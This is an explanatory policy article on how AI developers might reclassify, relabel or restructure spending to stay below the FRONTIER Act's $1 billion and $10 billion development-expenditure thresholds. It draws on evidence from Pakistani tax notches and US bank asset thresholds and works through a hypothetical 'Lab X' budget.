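# How firms could reclassify spending to stay under AI regulatory thresholds

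## Spending triggers in AI law and why they were proposed

A coverage threshold is the number a company or model must reach before a law's duties apply to it. Such thresholds are common. In many countries, shops start charging sales tax once their turnover passes a set figure, and banks face stricter supervision once their assets do. Legislators in the United States have built their bills on advanced AI around thresholds because those bills target very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted five to ten American firms at the technical frontier.

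The laws and bills set thresholds using training compute, revenue or spending. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that computers perform while a model learns from data. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Revenue is the money a company receives from its customers. Spending is the money it puts into AI research and development, and a threshold based on this amount is a spending trigger. Much of the argument over AI law is about the difference between measuring a single model, as compute does, and measuring the company behind it, as revenue and spending do.

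A spending trigger depends on a figure that the company compiles itself. Its finance staff must assign each dollar to a category, a period and a legal entity, and each assignment leaves some room for choice. There is almost no direct evidence of how far AI companies would use that room. Congress has not enacted a spending trigger for AI, so no company has yet had a federal one to avoid. The evidence on how firms behave near such thresholds comes from other fields, chiefly tax, research credits and bank regulation.

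### The tiers and the spending definition in the FRONTIER Act

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains a spending trigger and a definition for it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925.

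The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and the lowest depends on compute alone. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained or started to train such a model.

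The two higher tiers have revenue and spending thresholds. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures". A very large frontier developer has gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in the same expenditures. The figures include the developer's affiliates, meaning companies linked to it by control, and cover the 36 months before the first day of each calendar month.

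The bill puts a company in the large tier only if it both spends $1 billion on AI and has $50 million of revenue over 36 months. Averaged over the period, that is about $333 million of spending and less than $17 million of revenue a year. Few companies that can spend that much will have so little revenue, so the spending threshold will almost always determine whether a company is in the large tier. The exception is a laboratory funded by investors, which could spend $5 billion on AI and stay out of the tier for as long as it sold almost nothing.

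A hypothetical company, Lab X, has trained one model past 10^26 operations, has well over $50 million in revenue, and has spent $1.6 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. That puts it in the large tier and far below the very large one. To leave the large tier, Lab X would have to bring its reported spending below $1 billion by removing just over $600 million, or about 37.5 percent of the total.

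Whether it could do so depends on how expenditures are defined. They are "amounts paid or incurred" in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes bills that a company owes but has not yet settled. They count "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized" in the company's accounts or tax returns. A company that expenses a cost charges all of it against this year's profit, while one that capitalises it records an asset and spreads the cost over several years. Under this wording, a company gains nothing by switching between the two. The money must also be "attributable to" artificial intelligence "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation".

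That wording covers AI in general, so what Lab X spends on a small fraud-detection system counts alongside what it spends on its frontier model. What counts also depends largely on the words "attributable to", which have no formula behind them. Section 3 of the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lists the subjects on which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, is to write regulations. The list includes safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors and the criteria for a substantial modification of a model, but not rules for attributing expenditure.

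The same section lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must aim for levels that cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, considering factors such as inflation and more efficient chips and algorithms. At least every two years, the official must review whether an increase is warranted. If companies learned to report less than they spend, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds in response, and Congress would have to amend the Act.

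The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill sets out the duties of each tier, which show most clearly what a company would avoid by staying under the spending threshold. Every frontier developer, whatever it spends, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report describes the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over the model.

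A large developer has considerably more obligations. It must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The company must also pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year, register with the Under Secretary, and report catastrophic risks arising from its models, including models that only its own staff use. A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, or until one year after enactment if that is later.

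A company in the very large tier must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to continually assess whether the company's precautions are adequate. This body may see unredacted records at any time. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Each violation, at any tier, carries a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The Secretary can also suspend a dangerous model from any frontier developer, whatever its size, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. So if Lab X's spending fell below $1 billion, it would no longer need the framework, audit or registration, but it would still have to report incidents and be subject to emergency orders. The summary does not mention any requirement for companies below the threshold to report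 their spending, which would leave each developer to work out its own tier.

### Revenue tests and compute-cost tests

Spending thresholds in AI law predate the FRONTIER Act, and the earliest ones were based on the cost of computing. California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics complained that this threshold would cover increasingly ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so an amendment also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false reassurance, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

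The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, applied a similar test to the company as well as to the model. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. This was closer to a spending trigger than anything in SB 1047, but much narrower than the FRONTIER Act's measure because it excluded salaries, data and experiments that did not produce a frontier model.

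Both states then adopted revenue thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold for its basic tier and applies its heavier duties to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois has since passed a law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

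The first federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a discussion draft of June 2026 that followed the states in applying a $500 million revenue test to large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also required revenue above $50 million for a company to count as a frontier developer at all, whereas the state laws consider revenue only for the large tier.

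| Law or bill | Money test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | More than $100 million of compute to train one model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | More than $100 million of compute across a company's frontier models | Replaced by the enacted version |
| SB 53 (California) | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the large tier | Law |
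| RAISE Act, enacted version (New York) | More than $500 million in revenue, for the large tier | Law |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | More than $50 million in revenue for any frontier developer; more than $500 million for the large tier | Reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending; for the top tier, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Not enacted; revision announced |

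Seven weeks of consultation separated the June draft from the July bill. According to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional announcements, the revision narrowed the override of state law and sharpened the provisions on auditing and reporting. It also switched the coverage trigger to spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the sponsors tied coverage to research investment to spare smaller developers.

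Spending and revenue tests each cover some companies that the other misses. If Lab X earned $150 million a year, it would be outside the large tier in California and New York but inside it under the FRONTIER Act. A retailer with billions in sales and a $400 million AI programme would be inside the large tier in California and New York if it had trained a frontier model, but outside it under the FRONTIER Act. Revenue includes everything a company sells, while spending is closer to how much AI development it does, which is what the sponsors were trying to regulate. However, companies have had less reason to define spending carefully.

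### The case for regulating companies

The fullest argument for this kind of trigger came a year before the FRONTIER Act, from Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They argued that a frontier AI law should apply to the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, rather than to models above a compute threshold, as SB 1047 would have done, or to uses of AI, as the EU's AI Act largely does. In their view, regulating uses imposes compliance costs on everyone who adopts the technology. Ball wrote his part before he joined the White House science office.

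Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mostly against the compute threshold. They accept proxies in general, since laws use them constantly, but consider training compute a poor one. No research had shown that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to be dangerous; supporters of SB 1047 chose the number to cover the generation after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more computing time to think about each question. A threshold on training compute does not account for those gains. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many much larger models in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

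Compute is also hard to count. When legislators first adopted such thresholds, the usual assumption was that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took about 99 percent of the training budget. By mid-2025 observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20 percent and rising. It is also unclear whether the count should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use counts as training if a model keeps learning while customers use it. If a covered model helps to discover a cheaper design, legislators must also decide whether the law should cover the resulting model. Two states could answer these questions differently, leaving a model regulated in one state but not the other.

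A regulator could update the threshold regularly, but that takes expertise the government lacks, and a better-chosen number would still measure the wrong thing. Writing a law that names the dangerous properties directly is also hard, because researchers disagree about how to detect them, and the two authors think much of the value of regulation lies in gathering evidence before those properties are obvious.

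Their alternative was a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute. They pointed to banking and insurance, where American law has long supervised firms because their products change too fast to regulate one by one. A rule that applies to the company can also cover conduct that isn't tied to a particular model, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They presented this as the main structure for frontier regulation, with a smaller role for model-based and use-based rules.

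Measuring spending instead of compute removes several of the counting problems. Lab X's spending on synthetic data, failed runs and automated research all counts toward the total without a special rule. The continual learning problem remains, because a company whose model learns while serving customers still has to split one computing bill between development and operation. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that developers would have an incentive to keep models just under a compute threshold, and that regulators would respond with burdensome audits of training practices. A spending threshold gives companies the same incentive to stay just under it, though they would do so through accounting rather than engineering.

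The complaint that compute thresholds cover too many companies has persisted. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was circulating a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, instead criticized the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A $1 billion spending trigger addresses Sacks's worry about startups fairly directly, since few startups spend close to that much.

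The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of the Carnegie proposal. It adds a spending trigger but keeps the compute threshold, so a company that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations stays outside the Act however much it spends. Even a company in the large tier needs to apply its framework only to its frontier models, which don't include small but capable models like o1-mini. Under the July text, a company can therefore avoid the heavier duties by staying below either the spending or the compute threshold.

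### Where the bills stood in December 2026

No federal spending trigger was law at the start of December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill was still pending in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

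On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for frontier laboratories, but gives no numerical threshold for which laboratories it would cover. Targeted News Service carried a discussion draft on 2 December. The next day Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service).

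Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. The updated FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Neither the comparison nor the sponsors' announcements give the coverage thresholds, so it is unclear whether Trahan's revision keeps the July tiers of $1 billion and $10 billion, or whether SAFE or MONITOR contains a spending trigger at all.

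SAFE, one of the newer bills, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If regulators expressed such a limit in dollars, the definition of spending would matter even to companies far above any threshold, because it would cap what they could do. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. A company in Lab X's position could therefore face a revenue test under California and New York law and a different test under federal law, and an accounting change that helped with one might not help with the others.

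The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Any sponsor who still wants a spending trigger will then have to reintroduce it and could rewrite the definition.

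## Why a company would stay under a threshold, and what banks did

A spending trigger creates a notch, a point where a small change in a reported number brings a large jump in cost or benefit. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer that has spent $999 million on AI over 36 months would need no safety framework, auditor or registration, but at $1 billion it would need all three.

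Most burdens grow more smoothly. If a tax takes 10 percent of profit, an extra $1,000 of profit adds $100 to the bill, and a company has no reason to stop at any particular figure. If the rate is 10 percent up to a cutoff and 12 percent on profit above it, each extra $1,000 above the cutoff adds $120. Economists call this change in rate a kink. Above it, the company keeps a little less of each extra dollar, but its total bill never jumps.

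*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) uses tax records to study the notches that Pakistan's income tax used to have. A taxpayer who moved into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on their whole income, including the part below the cutoff. Suppose the rate rises from 10 to 12 percent above an income of 1,000. Someone earning 1,000 keeps 900, while someone earning 1,010 keeps about 889. Take-home income returns to 900 only at earnings of about 1,023 (1,000 + 20/0.88, where 20 is the jump in tax at the cutoff and 0.88 is the share of income kept above it). Nobody who understood the schedule would choose an income between 1,000 and 1,023, since they could work less and keep more.

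The large tier of the FRONTIER Act works more like a fixed charge than a higher rate. A framework and an audit probably cost about the same whether a company has spent $1 billion or $1.6 billion, so the charge is largest relative to spending for companies just above the threshold.

### When avoidance pays

A company gains from avoidance when the duties it escapes would cost more than the manipulation plus the expected penalty, or B > M + pF. B is the yearly cost of the duties, and M is the yearly cost of getting under the threshold, including lawyers, accountants and any business the company gives up. F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the company has to pay it.

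No company has yet complied with the FRONTIER Act, so any figure for B is a guess. Suppose the framework, the audit and the registration would cost Lab X $15 million a year, and that it could rearrange its accounts for $3 million a year. If the arrangement is lawful, p is zero and Lab X saves $12 million a year.

If the arrangement requires a false statement, the company risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day under the Act, or $365 million for a full year without a framework. At that maximum, avoidance pays only if the chance of punishment is below 12/365, or about 3.3 percent. If a court counted the missing framework, audit and registration as three separate violations, the break-even chance would fall to about 1.1 percent. Heavy fines can therefore deter false reporting even when the regulator catches few offenders. They don't deter an arrangement that the definition allows,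 so the wording of a spending trigger matters more than the size of the fine.

B is a net cost, and for some companies it is small. A published framework may reassure customers and investors, which offsets part of the expense. Companies in the large tier of California's SB 53 may already write a framework, so the federal tier mainly adds the audit and the registration. But a company may also dislike an outside auditor for non-financial reasons, such as fear of leaks or of an embarrassing finding.

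### Ways of getting under the line

A real response changes the activity itself. Lab X could cancel a training run or hire fewer researchers until its 36-month total fell below $1 billion. This is the most burdensome way to get under the threshold, because the company gives up research it wanted to do.

Relabelling changes the category in which a company reports its research, but not the research itself. Lab X might record the salaries of people who improve its models as the cost of running a product. Research tax credits give companies the opposite incentive, to report ordinary costs as research. Restructuring moves the spending to another legal entity, such as a subsidiary or a partner, which then does the same work. Window dressing lowers the figure only for the date or period that the regulator measures, as the largest banks do when they shrink parts of their balance sheets at year-end.

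Any of these can be honest or dishonest. If Lab X moves fifty engineers from training models to building a billing system, its development spending really has fallen, but if it only records them as billing staff while they keep training models, its report is false. Many cases are less clear. An engineer may spend the morning on a customer's problem and the afternoon using what she learned to improve the next model, and the Act does not specify how to divide her salary. A company could defend a wide range of development figures in good faith, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had chosen the lowest one dishonestly.

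Kleven and Waseem separated real responses from changes in reporting among wage earners in Pakistan by comparing the wages they declared with those their employers reported to the tax authority. About two-thirds of the wage earners' response to the notches was real, and the rest was in reporting. Kleven and Waseem also found people shifting income between categories. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed, at much higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Unusually many taxpayers reported a share just below 50 percent, and unusually few reported one just above it.

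### How economists detect avoidance

Kleven and Waseem's method relies on bunching, an unusual cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold. The number of taxpayers should change smoothly as income rises, but a notch leaves too many people just below the threshold and too few just above it. Economists estimate the smooth curve from incomes further away and measure how far the real numbers depart from it. The method needs precise data because rounding and misremembering in surveys blur the cluster. Kleven and Waseem had the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008.

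They found large, sharp clusters of self-employed people below every notch and gaps above it, with smaller clusters and gaps among wage earners. When a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule without notches, the clusters at the old cutoffs disappeared.

Among taxpayers who would have been better off earning less, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed did not reduce their income. Kleven and Waseem calculated that without this inertia the clusters would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. People who had filed taxes before, or who showed other signs of sophistication, were less likely to make this mistake. A company that can spend $1 billion on AI has a finance department and outside lawyers, so it is unlikely to overlook a threshold.

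This test would not work on AI companies, because bunching shows up only across many firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's five to ten frontier firms are too few. A single company that reports $980 million may simply have spent that much. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that even American banks were too few near the higher thresholds of $50 billion and $250 billion to draw a conclusion. A regulator who suspected an AI company of avoiding a spending trigger would have to go through that company's books.

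### The thresholds in American bank regulation

Banks are the closest well-studied comparison, because Congress imposed heavy duties on banks above certain sizes and then changed one of the thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, based the thresholds on total assets, which are mostly the loans and securities a bank holds.

At $10 billion, a bank came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency that enforced nineteen consumer protection regulations and had a 924-page manual for its examiners. The bank also had to run annual stress tests, which forecast its losses in a bad economy, and set up a risk committee with independent directors. A cap on the fees banks charged shops for debit-card payments cut the average fee by about half. Morgan and Yang cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the cap cost the banks above the threshold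 about $10 billion a year in total. At $50 billion, a bank also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and more stress tests, and had to write an annual plan for how it could be wound down in an orderly way if it failed.

Congress loosened these rules in 2018, and regulators wrote the details in 2019. The new framework took effect in 2020. It kept the $10 billion threshold with some changes and replaced the $50 billion threshold with several higher ones.

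| Total assets | Main duties that begin there | Position |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Consumer Bureau supervision, cap on debit-card fees, risk committee; company-run stress tests under the 2010 rules | Kept, with some requirements changed |
| $50 billion | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, more stress tests, failure plans | Replaced from 2020 |
| $100 billion | Regulator's stress test every two years, liquidity rules | New |
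| $250 billion | Regulator's stress test every year, extra leverage requirement, tighter liquidity rules | New |
| $700 billion | Yearly company-run stress tests, stricter liquidity rules; losses on certain securities count against capital | New |

### What banks did at $10 billion

Morgan and Yang looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets from about five years before the Dodd-Frank Act to about five years after it. They counted each bank once per quarter. Before the Act, 48 percent of these observations were below $10 billion, and afterwards 77 percent were. They found no such shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion in assets.

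They also followed banks that had at least $9 billion but had not reached $10 billion. Before the Act, 25 of 167 such cases, or 15 percent, crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for the next four quarters. Afterwards, 16 of 217 did, or 7 percent.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used the same crowding to estimate what the rules cost banks. The data covered about 40,000 bank-quarters from 2001 to 2019, for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and the cost estimates used the years between the Dodd-Frank Act and the 2018 reform. In the paper's model, each bank has a most profitable size, and crossing a threshold takes away a fixed fraction of its profit. A bank therefore earns more by shrinking to the threshold if it is just over it, but not if it is far over.

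A bank is indifferent between shrinking to the threshold and accepting the rules when t = 1 − (d + 1)e^(−d), where t is the cost of the rules as a share of profit and d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bank's preferred size to the threshold. When d is small, t is close to d²/2. A bank that shrinks by 1 percent from its best size loses only about 0.005 percent of its profit, and one that shrinks by 10 percent loses about 0.5 percent. Because shrinking slightly reduces profit so little, even modest rules can produce a visible cluster of banks just under the threshold.

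Alvero and colleagues estimated that crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41 percent of its annual profit, and that crossing $50 billion cost a further 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs together came to $4.16 million a year, or the pay of about 52 compliance officers. At those costs, a bank had a reason to shrink below $10 billion only if it would otherwise have had up to about $11 billion, and below $50 billion only if it would otherwise have had up to about $52 billion. Using the same method, they found no cost at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rules took effect, and none at $10 billion or $50 billion before 2010.

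These estimates are far below the costs banks reported. A survey by *Bank Director* magazine put the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules at 9.9 percent of annual profit, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, put it at 1.8 percent. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflated their answers to win lighter regulation. Their figure depends on a model, though it held up when they changed the assumed distribution of bank sizes. Legislators who set a threshold for AI companies will probably hear similar claims about compliance costs, and those claims are likely to overstate B.

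Lab X has spent 1.6 times the threshold, so in the formula d is 0.47 and t is about 8 percent. If its profits depended on its scale as a bank's do, the duties would have to cost 8 percent of profit before it cancelled $600 million of research to escape them. That is about twenty times the estimated cost at the $10 billion bank threshold. AI laboratories may have no profits at all, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a company in Lab X's position would rather comply than shrink. Relabelling doesn't require the company to give up any research. Its cost depends on how much the company must reclassify and how easily it can defend each reclassification.

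### Slower growth, then a merger

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) includes an event study, a method that infers expected costs from how share prices move around news. The results implied that investors expected the Act to cost banks above the thresholds more than those below. The paper also found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and total loans more slowly than other banks and charged companies higher interest rates.

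Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, focused on the $10 billion threshold and compared 2003–2008 with 2011–2016. To measure slower growth, they compared banks with $8–10 billion in assets to banks with $6–8 billion and $10–15 billion. To measure acquisitions, they compared banks with $9–12 billion to banks with $6–9 billion and $12–15 billion. In both cases they measured whether the gap between the groups changed after the Act, so that a boom or recession affecting all the banks alike would cancel out.

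Banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in deposits less quickly, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. While they waited below the threshold, their investment portfolios grew more slowly and they earned a lower return on their assets. The banks they then bought were larger and riskier than earlier targets.

Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. The low crossing rate that Morgan and Yang found therefore mostly reflects delay, as banks waited until they could cross by a wide margin.

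Allison Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that the jump happened because the new requirements were largely fixed costs, which banks wanted to spread over as many assets as possible. A bank with $10.1 billion in assets pays almost as much for compliance as one with $15 billion but has much less income to cover it. *Bright Lines (2018)*, a Wharton policy brief, found that banks approaching the line became more likely to make an acquisition, paid more for it and bought bigger targets. Research from the Kansas City Fed found that, over the long run, banks near a key Dodd-Frank threshold grew faster on average, mostly by merging, while those that didn't merge grew more slowly.

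The two studies disagree about whether banks' slower growth affected borrowers. Bouwman and colleagues found higher rates on large loans shared by several banks. Ballew and colleagues found no change in interest income or in rates on small construction loans, and concluded that the slowdown affected banks' holdings of securities rather than their lending. When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with itself over time, the effects were about the same size, but the estimates were too uncertain to be statistically significant.

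### What happened when the line moved

If the $50 billion threshold had been holding banks back, they should have stopped clustering below it once the 2018 reform removed it. In about a year of data after the reform, Alvero and colleagues' estimate of the cost at $50 billion fell almost to zero, and their estimate at $10 billion fell by about half.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), by Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang, covers a longer period, from 2016 to 2023. Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards the cluster shrank, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often.

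Banks then began to cluster near the new thresholds. Those between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but began to gather at around $90 billion. A weaker cluster appeared below $250 billion, where the rules mostly tighten existing duties instead of adding new ones. Only six banks were between $600 billion and $800 billion, too few to study the $700 billion threshold.

Banks still grew past the new thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are small, and pandemic deposits and inflation also increased banks' assets in those years. Still, the pattern at $50 billion is good evidence that the rules caused the crowding, because it formed when Congress created the threshold and faded when regulators removed it.

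Firms can also lobby to have a threshold raised. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that banking associations had asked the Federal Reserve to raise the 2019 thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, and to adjust them automatically after that. Zywicki's *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026) argues that badly chosen cutoffs replace judgment about risk instead of supporting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds as objective, transparent and hard to exploit through regulatory arbitrage, but warns of "cliff" effects.

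### From banks to AI companies

The main difference between a bank's assets and an AI company's development spending is that bank assets are harder to reclassify. Banks report total assets every quarter on standard forms, and the $10 billion rule counts everything under one parent company, so a bank cannot avoid it by splitting into two smaller banks with the same parent. A bank that wants to stay under the threshold mostly has to limit its assets, and the studies accordingly found slower deposit growth and smaller securities holdings. AI development spending has no standard reporting form and no settled rule for what counts. Judging from the definitions, an AI company with the same incentive would probably change its reports before it changed its research.

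AI companies may also grow too quickly to stay under a threshold for long. The average bank in Alvero and colleagues' data grew by 7.7 percent a year, and at that rate it would go from $9 billion to $10 billion in about 17 months. A laboratory whose spending doubles every year would take its 36-month total from $900 million to $1 billion in less than two months. To stay below the threshold for a year, it would have to stop growing or reclassify a larger amount every month. Such a company could realistically delay the framework and audit by only some months.

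By the same logic, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI probably wouldn't bother to reclassify spending, because none of them could plausibly get under either threshold by accounting. Alphabet and Meta each reported more than $40 billion of research and development expense for 2024 in their annual reports. Those totals include work unrelated to AI, but a quarter of either would pass the $10 billion threshold in one year. Press reports put OpenAI's research and development costs at $6.7 billion for the first half of 2025 alone, so its total over 36 months is very probably above $10 billion.

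Companies near $1 billion are harder to identify. They are likely to be younger laboratories that publish few accounts, and any general research expense they do publish does not match the Act's definition. A developer that has raised a few billion dollars from investors could be on either side of the threshold, depending on how it classifies its costs. The $10 billion threshold could matter to a company growing beyond $1 billion, and the reason to avoid it is stronger because the top tier adds the independent verification organisation.

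### Lab X's budget

Lab X is a deliberately difficult case because it has to remove more than a third of its spending, while a company just over the threshold might need to remove only 2 or 3 percent. Lab X's spending of $1,600 million over 36 months breaks down as follows.

| Item | Amount over 36 months | What a loose definition leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $400 million | How much of each person's time is AI development |
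| Rented compute | $600 million, of which $250 million paid in cloud credits | Whether credits count as spending, and at what value |
| Its own chips | $300 million | Whether to count the purchase price at once or spread it over several years |
| Data, security and evaluation | $150 million | Whether these are development at all |
| Work by a partner laboratory | $150 million | Whether the spending belongs to Lab X or to the partner |

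Suppose first that the law is much vaguer than the FRONTIER Act. It covers any company that "spends at least $1,000 million on AI development" in 36 months, and defines none of those words. A careful lawyer could then argue about something in every row of the table.

However, excluding any single row would not bring Lab X below the threshold. Without rented compute, the largest item, it would still report exactly $1,000 million, and the tier includes firms that spend "at least" that much. Excluding both the cloud credits and the partner's work would remove $400 million and leave Lab X $200 million over. Excluding the chips as well would bring the reported total down to $900 million. Lab X would therefore need at least two separate arguments to succeed, and each additional one gives a regulator another chance to object.

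## What counts as spending on AI development

Lab X already has several totals for research and development, because accountants, tax advisers and government statisticians define it differently. The FRONTIER Act's definition differs from all of theirs, but a company that wanted a low figure could borrow arguments from whichever suited it. Lab X could do this most easily with the staff and computing rows of its budget.

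### The definitions companies already use

American companies calculate the research and development figure in their published accounts under ASC 730, part of the US accounting rules. Research means a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new product or process. Development means turning that knowledge into a design for something new or significantly better, which includes building prototypes and testing alternatives. Routine changes to an existing product don't count, even if they improve it, nor does fixing faults in something already on sale. The total includes pay, materials, contractors' fees, depreciation on equipment and a reasonable share of overheads, but not general administration without a clear link to research.

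Separate rules, ASC 350-40, cover software that a company builds for its own use. They apply to a model that customers use only over the internet, because the customers never receive a copy. These rules mostly determine when a cost reduces profit, but they can also move it out of the research line, since companies usually report the yearly charge for finished software as a cost of sales. Moving a cost this way does not reduce the spending counted under the FRONTIER Act, which ignores whether a company capitalises it.

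Tax law has a broad definition of research spending and a narrow one. Section 174A of the tax code, which Congress added in 2025, lets a company immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, while section 174 requires it to deduct the cost of foreign research over fifteen years. Both sections treat all software development as research, including ordinary programming that ASC 730 might leave out. Section 41, which gives a tax credit for research, is much stricter. The work must take place in the United States and involve experiments to resolve a technical uncertainty, and only wages, supplies, rented computers and part of contractors' fees count.

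Governments measure national research with the Frascati Manual, a guide from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Work counts as research if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

Suppose Lab X runs the same experiment twice, once on rented chips and once on its own. The section 41 research tax credit counts the rent but not the depreciation on the lab's own chips, because it excludes depreciable equipment. The accounting standard ASC 730 counts both. The comparison below covers these and other costs.

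| Cost | Published accounts (ASC 730) | Research deduction (174 and 174A) | Research credit (41) | Frascati Manual | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing for experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
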